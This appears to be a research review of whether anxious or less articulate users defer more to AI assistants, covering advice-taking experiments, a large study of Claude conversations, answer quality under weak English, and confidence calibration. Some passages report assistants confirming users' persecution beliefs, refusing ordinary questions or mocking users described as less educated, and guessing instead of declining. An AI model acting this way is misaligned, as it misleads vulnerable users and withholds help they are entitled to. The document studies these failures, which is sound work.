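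He had been unable to write the story on his own, and he proudly gave the printed book to friends and family. A test that measured only how often he accepted ChatGPT's wording would not have shown why he wanted it.

Tools like these might also change how listeners treat a speaker. In the courtroom experiments, people rated witnesses who hedged and hesitated as less competent, so an app that removes the hesitations could help its user be judged more fairly. None of these AI studies measured listeners' reactions. The fluency could also hide the app's mistakes. If the app says "Monday" when its user meant "Wednesday", the listener will hear a clear, confident sentence and have less reason to ask whether it is right.

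## Does distress make users defer more?

Distress may make people defer more, but the evidence is weak. The main experiments used advice from humans, and there are reasons to doubt their data. A large study of conversations with Claude found more signs of harmful influence when users were vulnerable, but it can't show that distress was the cause or that fluent wording played a part. No published experiment seems to have tested how distressed people respond to wrong answers from an AI.

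Unlike trouble with reading, anxiety is something that researchers can assign at random, by showing some people a frightening film.

### Anxiety and human advice

Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) reported eight experiments in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*. In the first, 102 students estimated three strangers' weights from photographs. About half then watched a clip of a mountaineering accident from the film *Vertical Limit*, and the rest watched a documentary about fish. All the students could ask to see another person's estimates before estimating the weights again. Ninety percent of the anxious students asked, compared with 72% of the calm ones.

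The researchers then measured how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, ignoring it, to 1, adopting it completely. If you guess that a jar holds $10 in coins, an adviser says $20 and you settle on $15, the weight is 0.5. Among students who asked for advice, anxious students gave it an average weight of 0.55, compared with 0.39 for calm students.

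This doesn't show that anxiety made their judgement worse. The advice in this experiment was good, and averaging two equally well-informed estimates usually improves accuracy, so a weight near 0.5 is sensible. Experiments that varied the adviser produced more worrying results.

In one study, 118 students guessed the value of coins in jars. Some learned that their adviser had previously come within 25 cents of the right answer 80% of the time, and others learned that the figure was 50%. In another study, of 139 students, some learned that their adviser would earn money if the student guessed accurately, and others learned that the adviser would earn money if the student guessed too high.

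| Adviser | Weight given by calm students | Weight given by anxious students |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Accurate 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Paid for the student's accuracy | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Paid when the student guesses too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Calm students gave less weight to the less trustworthy adviser, who had a conflict of interest, but anxious students did not. Suppose a student's first guess is $10 and this adviser says $20. With these average weights, a calm student would move to $11.50 and an anxious one to $16.10. So anxiety seems to have made students defer more and distinguish less well between good and bad sources.

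The evidence about discrimination is less clear than the table suggests. In the conflict-of-interest experiment, the difference between anxious and calm students' responses to the two advisers just missed statistical significance. Also, an adviser who guesses the coins to within 25 cents half the time is fairly accurate, so the calm students may have been wrong to give that adviser so little weight.

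### Why anxiety might have this effect

Gino and colleagues propose that anxiety makes people less confident in their own judgement, so they give more weight to other people's. Someone unsure of their own estimate will also find a wider range of answers plausible, so bad advice stands out less. In an experiment with 103 adults, calm participants rated the quality of reasonable estimates at 5.44 out of 7 and unreasonable ones at 3.86. Anxious participants rated the reasonable estimates at 5.56 and the unreasonable ones at 5.29.

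Anxiety may make people rely more on advice by lowering their self-confidence rather than by making them think less clearly. In an experiment with 122 people, anxiety slowed participants on a Stroop test, which involves naming the colour of a word's letters when the word itself names another colour. But slowness did not predict how much weight they gave to advice. Low self-confidence did, and accounting for it cut the estimated effect of anxiety by about half. These results fit the finding that time pressure barely changed how often people followed a rigged assistant's wrong answers. However, the researchers measured self-confidence without manipulating it, so something else could have both lowered confidence and increased reliance on advice.

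Different kinds of distress had different effects. In an experiment with 127 students, those who had watched a man being treated unfairly became angry, felt more confident in their estimates and gave advice less weight than calm students did. A user might therefore defer less than usual when furious with a benefits office, but more when frightened of losing the benefit.

### Doubts about the data

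The effects are surprisingly large, given that the experiments induced anxiety with only a film clip or a short writing task. In those that compared only anxious and calm people, anxiety raised the weight of advice by roughly d = 0.7 to 1.1 when people guessed about strangers' weights and jars of coins. By comparison, the effect of repetition on belief is about d = 0.4.

The calm students also gave unusually little weight to advice from advisers who seemed unreliable. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice from sources that seemed poor, 37% for neutral sources and 48% for good ones. The calm students moved only 11% and 15%, well below even the figure for poor sources, so the gap between calm and anxious students may partly reflect how unusually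 little the calm ones moved.

A more serious problem is that a Harvard investigation concluded that Francesca Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, some of which journals later retracted. Gino denies wrongdoing and sued the university. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report where their data came from, her two co-authors on the anxiety paper say she was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments and that they don't know about the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results.

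This doesn't show that anything in the anxiety paper is false. But Many Co-Authors also records that a later paper on anxiety, by the same three researchers and others, was being retracted after an internal audit found unexplained problems in two of its datasets. No independent team seems to have published a direct replication of the 2012 experiments. The idea that anxiety lowers confidence and so increases deference is plausible, but it needs new data.

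*Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* argues that anxious people want emotional support as well as information from an adviser, and that a benevolent adviser can provide that support. If so, a kind tone might influence a frightened user more than a confident tone would. This effect would differ from the one polish is supposed to have.

### Vulnerable users in 1.5 million conversations

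In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people bring their troubles to an assistant. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might weaken a user's control over their own life: giving them false beliefs, replacing their value judgements with the assistant's, or leading them to act against their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, they mostly measured the *potential* for these distortions. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since patients often have good reason to defer to doctors.

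AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion and for four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: vulnerability, authority projection, emotional attachment and dependency. Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. Finally, the models summarised groups of similar conversations.

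Two of the amplifying factors are especially relevant here:

| Level | Vulnerability | Authority projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stable, with good judgement and support | Treats the assistant as a tool or an equal |
| Mild | Under some stress but coping | Sometimes treats it as an authority on a subject ("you're the expert on this") |
| Moderate | Acute distress, major upheaval or impaired decision-making | Regularly ranks its judgement above their own ("you know better than me") |
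| Severe | Acute crisis or immediate danger | Submits to it completely |

Vulnerability is thus broader than distress, since it also covers isolation and impaired judgement.

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The most common severe distortion was the potential for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in about one in 2,100, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in about one in 5,600. The true rates of harm are probably higher, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never tell it.

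As vulnerability increased, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common, and so did signs of actual distortion among the conversations with that potential. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly linked to these signs.

### What the link with vulnerability can mean

Part of this link could come from the topic of conversation. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, and people in distress are probably more likely to be discussing relationships than software.

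Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is 8% in conversations about relationships and 1% in conversations about software, whether or not the user is vulnerable. If 80% of vulnerable users' conversations are about relationships and the rest are about software, their overall rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 1% = 6.6%. If only 10% of other users' conversations are about relationships and the rest are about software, their overall rate is 1.7%. Vulnerable users would then appear to face nearly four times the risk, only because more of their conversations are about relationships.

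Long conversations could have a similar effect. Many of the most troubling ones lasted dozens or hundreds of exchanges, giving users more time to reveal a crisis and the assistant more chances to say something harmful.

The labels are another source of uncertainty. Opus 4.5 rated both the vulnerability and the distortion, so a tendency to rate both higher in emotional conversations would create a link between them. Its ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that people had not rated severe. The definitions also overlap. For example, a user who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" shows severe potential for distorted value judgements, but the same words could easily count as authority projection.

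The results cover only one company's assistant, and other assistants have different habits and attract different users. Sharma and colleagues also didn't measure fluency, and all the users received Claude's usual prose.

The study comes closest to addressing wording with *false precision*, the second most common way Claude risked giving users false beliefs. This means giving a specific answer to a question nobody can answer that precisely. "There is an 85% chance he'll text by Friday" sounds like the result of a calculation, whereas "he'll probably be in touch" sounds like a guess. Some summaries describe the assistant assigning people percentages of blame, or telling users to "wait 3-4 hours" as part of a plan for romantic messages. A frightened person may badly want this kind of certainty. But the study didn't compare precise answers with vaguer ones, so we don't know whether the numbers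 made users more likely to believe the answers.

### Being agreed with is not deference

Claude most often risked giving users false beliefs by agreeing with them. In some conversations, users believed an organised conspiracy was stalking them, and Claude told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". It made up information much less often.

Users defer when they give up their own judgement for the assistant's, which is different from being agreed with, though agreement can be comforting. A man who wakes with a tight chest and fears a heart attack defers if the assistant persuades him that it is only panic. If he had already decided it was panic and the assistant agrees, it has flattered his view without overriding it. In either case he may stay at home, which could kill him if he is having a heart attack.

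Transcripts often can't separate these cases because they don't show what the user thought before the assistant answered. In a clearer example from *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 study of problems that users reported with chatbots, a user with ADHD who assumed they were unable to do things complained that chatbots accepted this assumption. The user already held this belief and would have benefited from an assistant that challenged it.

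Agreement can still give an assistant unearned authority if it makes someone more certain. In the conversations about persecution, users began with a suspicion, treated each confirmation as proof and built more elaborate stories on it. If an assistant agrees with true and false suspicions alike, its agreement is not evidence for any of them. By the end, a user may have adopted details that came from the assistant, which is deference even though the conversation began with the assistant agreeing with the user.

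Deference is easier to see when users ask what to do. Some had Claude write their messages to partners, relatives and people they were dating, and sent them almost unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Someone too upset to find their own words could be especially at risk of this, though the study didn't measure how well users could express themselves.

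The comparison between levels of vulnerability combined all three kinds of distortion, so it can't show whether vulnerable users deferred more, received more flattery or both.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs also scored above average, but those in which users had acted against their own values scored well below it. The low ratings are partly to be expected, because the researchers used regret as one sign of such actions. Still, the contrast suggests that users may not notice the harm when an assistant confirms a false belief.

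### What people say about trusting a chatbot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, surveyed 159 people and interviewed 17. Those with more severe social anxiety were more willing to use chatbots to cope with it. They particularly valued a listener that didn't judge them and seemed to understand their feelings. People with milder symptoms cared more about the chatbot's accuracy and about staying in control.

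Someone who dreads talking to people has more to gain from a chatbot and can value its patience without believing everything it tells them, so this finding doesn't establish that severe anxiety makes people gullible. Some participants with long experience of therapy preferred chatbots to inadequate therapists, which may be reasonable. The researchers recruited people who had social anxiety or were interested in using chatbots for it, and asked about their attitudes but did not test whether anyone accepted wrong advice.

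In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) followed 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least once a week. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews and could share their chats. Their trust grew partly from familiarity, as the assistant adapted to them. It also grew because they understood something about how the assistant worked and knew that they controlled the conversation, which suggests thoughtful use as well as attachment.

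This study has the most direct evidence about language. The assistants' personalised, positive and persuasive style seemed to encourage trust and make people less likely to remember they were talking to a machine. This is roughly what we would expect if fluent wording gave an assistant unearned authority, but it is the researchers' interpretation of conversations in which the style hardly varied. They also excluded anyone taking mental health medication, so the results may not apply to many of the people in most distress.

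Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined 114 conversations between 110 adults and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found signs of "emotional overreliance" in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' messages, and visible harm in 10.5% of the conversations. Their term covers dependence that is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces a person's autonomy, whether or not the person accepts a wrong answer. Leaving important judgements to the AI is only one form of it, so the 63.2% is not a rate of deference. Some users lost confidence in their own judgement, as the anxiety hypothesis predicts, but it is unclear from the conversations whether this made them defer or resulted from deferring.

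*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) reports similarly mixed accounts on Reddit. Many users described benefits from talking to AI about loneliness or distress, while others described dependence and unreliable mental health advice.

### The missing experiment

Recent studies come close to testing how distressed users respond to wrong AI advice, but each lacks either distress or human users. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) cites a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a language model's personal advice after one 20-minute conversation, sometimes on decisions that were hard to reverse. Two to three weeks later, following the advice had brought no measurable improvement in well-being. The trial shows that people readily act on such advice, but not that distress makes them more likely to do so.

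*Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 simulated users, based on documented cases, who express distress and delusions to language models. This design can test how assistants change their answers to anxious users, but not whether a real person would believe those answers.

In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to a calm or an anxious state, ask for their first answers, then show them right and wrong AI advice in plain or polished wording. The results would show whether anxiety only makes people defer more overall or also makes polished wording sway them more. Researchers could also measure participants' confidence before showing the advice, and restore it in some of the anxious participants to see whether they defer less.

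The questions would be hard to choose. It would be unethical to give frightened people wrong advice about their own chest pain, so researchers would probably have to use something harmless, such as coins in a jar. But someone who has just watched a climbing accident can ignore a jar of coins in a way that someone with chest pain can't ignore the pain. Real worry might make people accept the first confident answer, or it might make them check three other sources and then call a doctor.

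## Do less articulate users receive worse answers?

Less articulate users probably receive somewhat worse answers. Models tend to do worse when a question is in weak English or leaves out details. But researchers have mostly tested this with simulated users, so we don't know how large the gap is for real people.

The gap matters because the harm of deference depends on how often an assistant is wrong as well as on how often people accept its wrong answers. Suppose, using invented rates, that an assistant gives articulate users a wrong answer 10% of the time, and they accept 60% of those answers. It misleads them in 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of cases. If it gives less articulate users a wrong answer 15% of the time, and they accept 80% of those, it misleads them in 12% of cases. Even if they also accepted only 60%, it would mislead them in 9% of cases. Experiments with rigged assistants fix the error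 rate in advance, so they can measure only differences in acceptance.

### The same request in weaker English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how the quality of a request's English affects the answer. They built FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 English versions of real Chinese requests to chatbots. A language model translated the requests at four levels of skill on each of five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. One request at the lowest level begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate".

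The researchers gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. A one-point rise in one dimension of the request was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer's rating. Content and mechanics mattered most. The researchers left organisation out of this analysis because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions.

Each of these effects is small, but if they add together, raising a request from the lowest level to the highest on all four remaining dimensions would improve the answer by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using a model ten times larger improved it by only about 0.21 points.

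Models largely did not copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers. But in a separate analysis, three models did mirror weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Someone who uses simple, disordered English to ask for help with an email may therefore get back one that is grammatical but plain and poorly organised.

The figures are best treated as rough. The rating model's scores correlated at only 0.55 with those of human raters. For the lowest level of content, the translating model was instructed to make ideas vague or off-topic, so some of the drop in quality may come from missing information rather than poor English. In a further analysis of pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers, which suggests that the effects of the five dimensions are hard to separate.

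FABLE also covers only writing tasks, such as drafting, editing and translating, and only the first reply. A user can ask for changes to a poor draft, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this takes extra time and effort. It is probably hardest for people who struggle to explain what is wrong.

### Factual questions in weaker English

The closest evidence on factual questions comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*. They rewrote standard test questions in beginner's English, imitating the typical mistakes of speakers of eight languages, and added typing errors to some. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with ranges across the eight languages.

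| Model | Standard English | Many typos | Beginner's English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 68.8–73.7 | 64.1–68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 77.3 | 65.8–69.6 | 61.9–64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 62.6 | 55.3–58.8 | 49.5–52.7 |

Beginner's English alone roughly doubled GPT-5.2's error rate, from 14.3% to between 26.3% and 31.2%. In the invented example, the error rate rose by only half.

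Part of this drop may be an artefact of how the questions were rewritten. Liu and colleagues' method was meant to preserve each question's meaning, but a university-level question is hard to put into beginner's English without losing some of that meaning. Results on open-ended tasks were also less consistent. When models had to follow detailed instructions, heavy typing errors hurt performance more than beginner's English, which barely affected DeepSeek-V3.2.

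*Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* concluded that chatbots could answer real questions about the retina accurately even when the questions were badly phrased and misspelled. This is compatible with the other results, because an accurate answer might still have been better if the question had been clearer.

### When the model knows who is asking

An assistant might also treat people differently based on information it has about them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by adding a short biography of the user before an otherwise unchanged question. One biography described a Harvard-educated neuroscientist from Boston, and another described Alexei, a man from a small Russian village who had little schooling and imperfect English.

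Researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without a biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described a user with little education or a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. On science exam questions, only Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users in the main test. GPT-4's drop was small enough to be due to chance, although its accuracy fell by two to three points in a further test with other biographies of less educated users.

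The largest drop was between two Iranian users who differed only in education. Claude answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for the highly educated user and 69.3% for the one with little education.

Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which don't mislead users but did not count as correct answers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated users with foreign backgrounds, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For example, it would not tell one such user on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it told other users. About 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users used condescending or mocking language.

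The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to an assistant this way. Claude may also have treated some of them as characters to play. When asked how to beat inflation, it replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters," which sounds more like an impression of Alexei than an answer to him. Still, assistants that remember past conversations can gradually infer a user's schooling and background without an introduction.

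The peer-reviewed version of the paper came out in 2026, but it tested models from 2024. FABLE and the tests by Liu and colleagues show that weak English still makes newer models' answers worse. Neither repeated the biography experiment, so it is unclear whether current assistants still give worse answers to people described as less educated.

### Anxious questions

Distress can change an answer too. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker asked four chatbots what words such as "rare" and "common" mean in medical advice. They wrote the questions themselves, made some sound anxious, and varied how serious the condition was.

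Anxious wording made the odds that a chatbot would give no number 4.6 times as high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave numbers most often, left them out of 42.8% of its answers to anxious questions, compared with 30.9% of its answers overall. GPT-4o rarely gave a number to anyone. Answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer and slightly easier to read.

The missing number matters because people interpret these words very differently from regulators. In European guidance on drug labels, a "rare" side effect occurs in at most 1 in 1,000 people, but people on average take the word to mean about 1 in 10. A frightened user who reads only that a side effect is rare may therefore overestimate the risk a hundredfold and stop taking the tablets.

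Numbers from these chatbots would not have helped much, however. When Jackson and colleagues required a number, the chatbots put "rare" at 4.2% on average, still over 40 times the European limit. Newer models may do better. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, GPT-5.4 chose words for probabilities much as experts do, but that test did not include anxious questions.

A longer, easier answer might be what an anxious person needs. But in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them find errors, so a long, reassuring reply with no numbers could seem more informative than it is.

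### Questions with something missing

The woman who typed "can cut half??" did not say which tablet she was taking. Suppose a fifth of the people who send this message have slow-release tablets. An assistant that always says yes will be wrong for 20% of them, however much it knows about medicines. To do better, it has to ask which tablet they have or explain how the answer depends on the tablet. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) similarly argues that some wrong health answers come from missing details about the patient rather than gaps in the model's medical knowledge.

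The best evidence on how real people ask medical questions comes from Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name relevant conditions and decide what kind of care they needed. Some participants could talk to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and health websites.

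When given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. In conversations with participants, they did so in only 66% to 73%. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later.

Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, participants often did not use it. Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7% of the listed conditions correct. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another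 held back a detail to test the model's suggestions.

These participants were members of the general public, and the models date from 2024. People who struggle with words plausibly leave out more than others, but the comparison between models with and without users doesn't test this. Participants also had a written description to draw on, whereas someone with real symptoms has to notice, remember and describe them. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), seven of 15 people who asked chatbots about their health were unsure of details such as when symptoms had occurred. They found that the chatbot ignored any detail they left blank, so some gave a rough guess and then worried about it.

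Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people, and they did well on different scenarios. For all the results from simulated users, including those on weak English and anxious wording, the gaps among real users could therefore be larger or smaller.

Incomplete questions also lowered accuracy in the tests by Sadi and colleagues. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test by Zada and colleagues in which evaluators rated only 31% of GPT-4's 94 answers to incomplete medical questions as correct.

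Asking for the missing details can recover some of the lost accuracy. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that chooses follow-up questions by how much information the answers are likely to provide. With laboratory results hidden from medical cases, its top diagnosis was correct 11.5 percentage points more often than that of a system that answered immediately. But a person with aphasia or little English may find follow-up questions hard to answer. Even in the study of 15 chatbot users, people who invited questions got an overwhelming list, and one then asked for "one question at a time".

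### Could plainer answers reduce deference?

The mirroring in FABLE could have an unexpected benefit. If less articulate users get less polished answers, they may trust those answers less. But the answers would also be worse, which could partly offset the benefit.

In the example at the start of this section, the assistant misled articulate users in 6% of cases. Suppose mirroring raises the error rate to 15% but makes the answers less convincing, so that users accept only 50% of the wrong ones. The assistant then misleads them in 7.5% of cases. Users would have to accept fewer than 40% of the wrong answers for that rate to fall below 6%.

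Such a large fall seems unlikely. The answers still have no obvious mistakes, and readers may notice weak organisation less easily than bad spelling. Simpler words could even make a wrong answer more convincing to a weak reader. Zhou and colleagues did not test how readers respond to mirrored answers. If plainness puts users off, it might also lead them to reject more of the assistant's correct answers.

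## Can an assistant say how sure it is, and do users respond?

An assistant can say how sure it is, but most models do this poorly unless developers prompt or train them for it. Users do respond to hedges, rejecting more wrong answers when the hedges are well placed but also right answers when they are not. Nearly all the evidence comes from fluent readers.

### Estimating a model's confidence

To check whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence, researchers need an estimate of that confidence, and one source is *token probabilities*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token before it writes each one. If someone asks whether they can split a tablet and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, that number is a rough measure of its confidence in that answer. This method takes little extra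 computation, but companies often hide the probabilities, and they can be far higher than the model's accuracy. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), GPT-4.1 chose puzzle pieces based on people's descriptions. Its token probabilities implied 97% confidence on average, but it chose the right piece only 53% of the time.

Another estimate comes from asking the same question again, as Liu and Cohan did. For a sentence $s$, it is

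$$\mathrm{conf}(s)=1-\frac{\text{number of new answers that contradict } s}{K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of new answers. If three out of ten contradict the sentence, its confidence is 0.7. This works without access to token probabilities, but generating the extra answers takes time and money.

Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. When Poelitz and colleagues had GPT-4.1 divide its belief among all the available pieces, it gave the piece it had chosen about 55% on average, very close to its real accuracy. But these numbers were hardly better than the token probabilities at separating right choices from wrong ones (both had an AUC of about 0.65).

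An answer is *faithful* if its hedging matches the model's internal confidence. A faithful answer can still mislead, because the model may be confidently wrong. Suppose a model always treats tablets as the ordinary kind. Its answer will be "yes, you can split it" ten times out of ten, so a faithful answer contains no hedge, but that answer is wrong for the woman with slow-release tablets.

Something similar happened in the puzzle task. When the researchers made people's instructions vaguer, the models made more errors and their stated uncertainty rose too. But when the researchers surrounded the right piece with similar ones, the error rate rose from 19% to 50% and stated uncertainty barely changed. Often, the models gave high confidence to one of the lookalikes.

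### Do the words match the confidence?

A model's default wording shows less of its uncertainty than the model can report when asked. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected people's ratings of how confident various hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small program to rate new sentences the same way. On one set of factual questions, the wording of GPT-5 mini's ordinary answers separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain raised this to 0.60, and asking it for a number from 0 to 100 raised it to 0.74. On a harder set, hedging on request did as well as giving a number (both 0.81).

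The results may be weak partly because, as Liu and Cohan found, a model's confidence is often much the same whichever hedge it uses. They also ranked each model's hedges by that confidence and compared the rankings across tasks. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the rankings also included sentences with no hedge, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.86. For these models, the presence of a hedge carries some information, but a reader who distinguishes "probably" from "possibly" may be finding a difference that isn't there.

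*Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested a different skill, putting given numbers into words. Nine models received 100 estimates of a risk, such as the chance of a flood, and chose one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how uncertain the estimates were. For example, if the estimated risk of harm is 5%, harm is "very unlikely" whether the estimate is based on a thousand patients or fifty, but the estimate based on fifty is much less certain.

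GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood and 0.37 for uncertainty. No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words rather than in the arithmetic.

The uncertainty scores probably make the models look worse than they are. The scoring penalised models for leaving some of the seven phrases unused, but even the least precise estimates in the test varied by only about 14 percentage points either way, so "completely uncertain" would have described none of them well. Comparing the phrases with the spread of the estimates instead of the simulated sample size raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood.

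### Training a model to report its confidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (June 2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google describe a way to train models to do better. They reward a model for stating its confidence faithfully, and reward it more if it also predicts how faithful it has been. *Metacognition*, which means monitoring one's own thinking, here refers to that prediction.

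The method has two stages. The first trains the model to give numbers:

1. The model learns a format in which every sentence of an answer comes with a confidence score.
2. It answers a large set of practice questions, hedging where it is uncertain, and rates how well its hedges match its confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 examples with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.
3. For each of these questions, the model writes a group of answers. Agreement among repeated answers gives an estimate of its internal confidence in each sentence, which the researchers compare with the score it stated.
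4. The model predicts what share of its stated scores were close to that estimate.
5. Training favours answers with faithful scores, especially those for which the prediction was accurate.

Let $F$ be the share of sentences in an answer whose stated confidence is close to the estimate, and $\hat F$ the model's prediction of that share. The accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z=1-(\hat F-F)^2$$

The *advantage* $A$ determines how strongly training favours an answer over the others in its group:

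$$A=(o-\bar o)+\begin{cases}(f-\bar f)(1+Z) & \text{if } f>\bar f\\ f-\bar f & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the answer's reward for faithfulness and $o$ is its reward for everything else, including correctness. The bars mark the group's averages.

Suppose three of an answer's four scores are faithful, so $F$ is 0.75, and its faithfulness reward is 0.2 above average. If the model predicted 0.75, $Z$ is 1 and the answer gets a bonus of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it predicted 0.25, $Z$ is 0.75 and the bonus is 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no extra credit for a good prediction, so a model can't gain by giving unfaithful scores and correctly predicting that they are unfaithful.

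In the second stage, another model rewrites the answer, replacing the numbers with suitable hedges. Developers can adapt the hedges to the audience without repeating the training.

The table shows how faithful two small models were, averaged over ten sets of questions. A score of 1 would mean that stated and internal confidence always matched.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With metacognitive feedback | After rewriting into words |
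|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

After training, both models were more faithful than much larger models that were given only a special prompt, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70) and GPT-5 (0.61). Both also answered at least as many questions correctly as before.

A more faithful model's confidence was not always a better guide to the truth. Llama's internal confidence matched its accuracy better after ordinary reinforcement learning than after training with metacognitive feedback, although both improved on the original model. Liu and colleagues also had people compare the hedges with those from an earlier training method. The raters overwhelmingly found the new hedges more natural and helpful, but the researchers did not test whether the hedges helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

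### How often current models guess

The bluntest way for an assistant to express doubt is to decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models do this on factual questions about subjects such as health and law. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and gives the share that it answered wrongly, instead of declining or answering only in part.

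| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is from November 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covered the model's release. The other figures are from October.

A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The test also gives each model a net score, the percentage of questions it got right minus the percentage it got wrong. If $a$ is the share it got right and $h$ the hallucination rate, then

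$$\text{net score}=a-h(1-a)$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. When Claude gave a full answer, it was wrong about one time in five, compared with one time in 14 for Gemini, but Claude gave more right answers overall. A user who can easily look things up may prefer Gemini's lower error rate, while someone with no other source may lose more when Gemini declines to answer.

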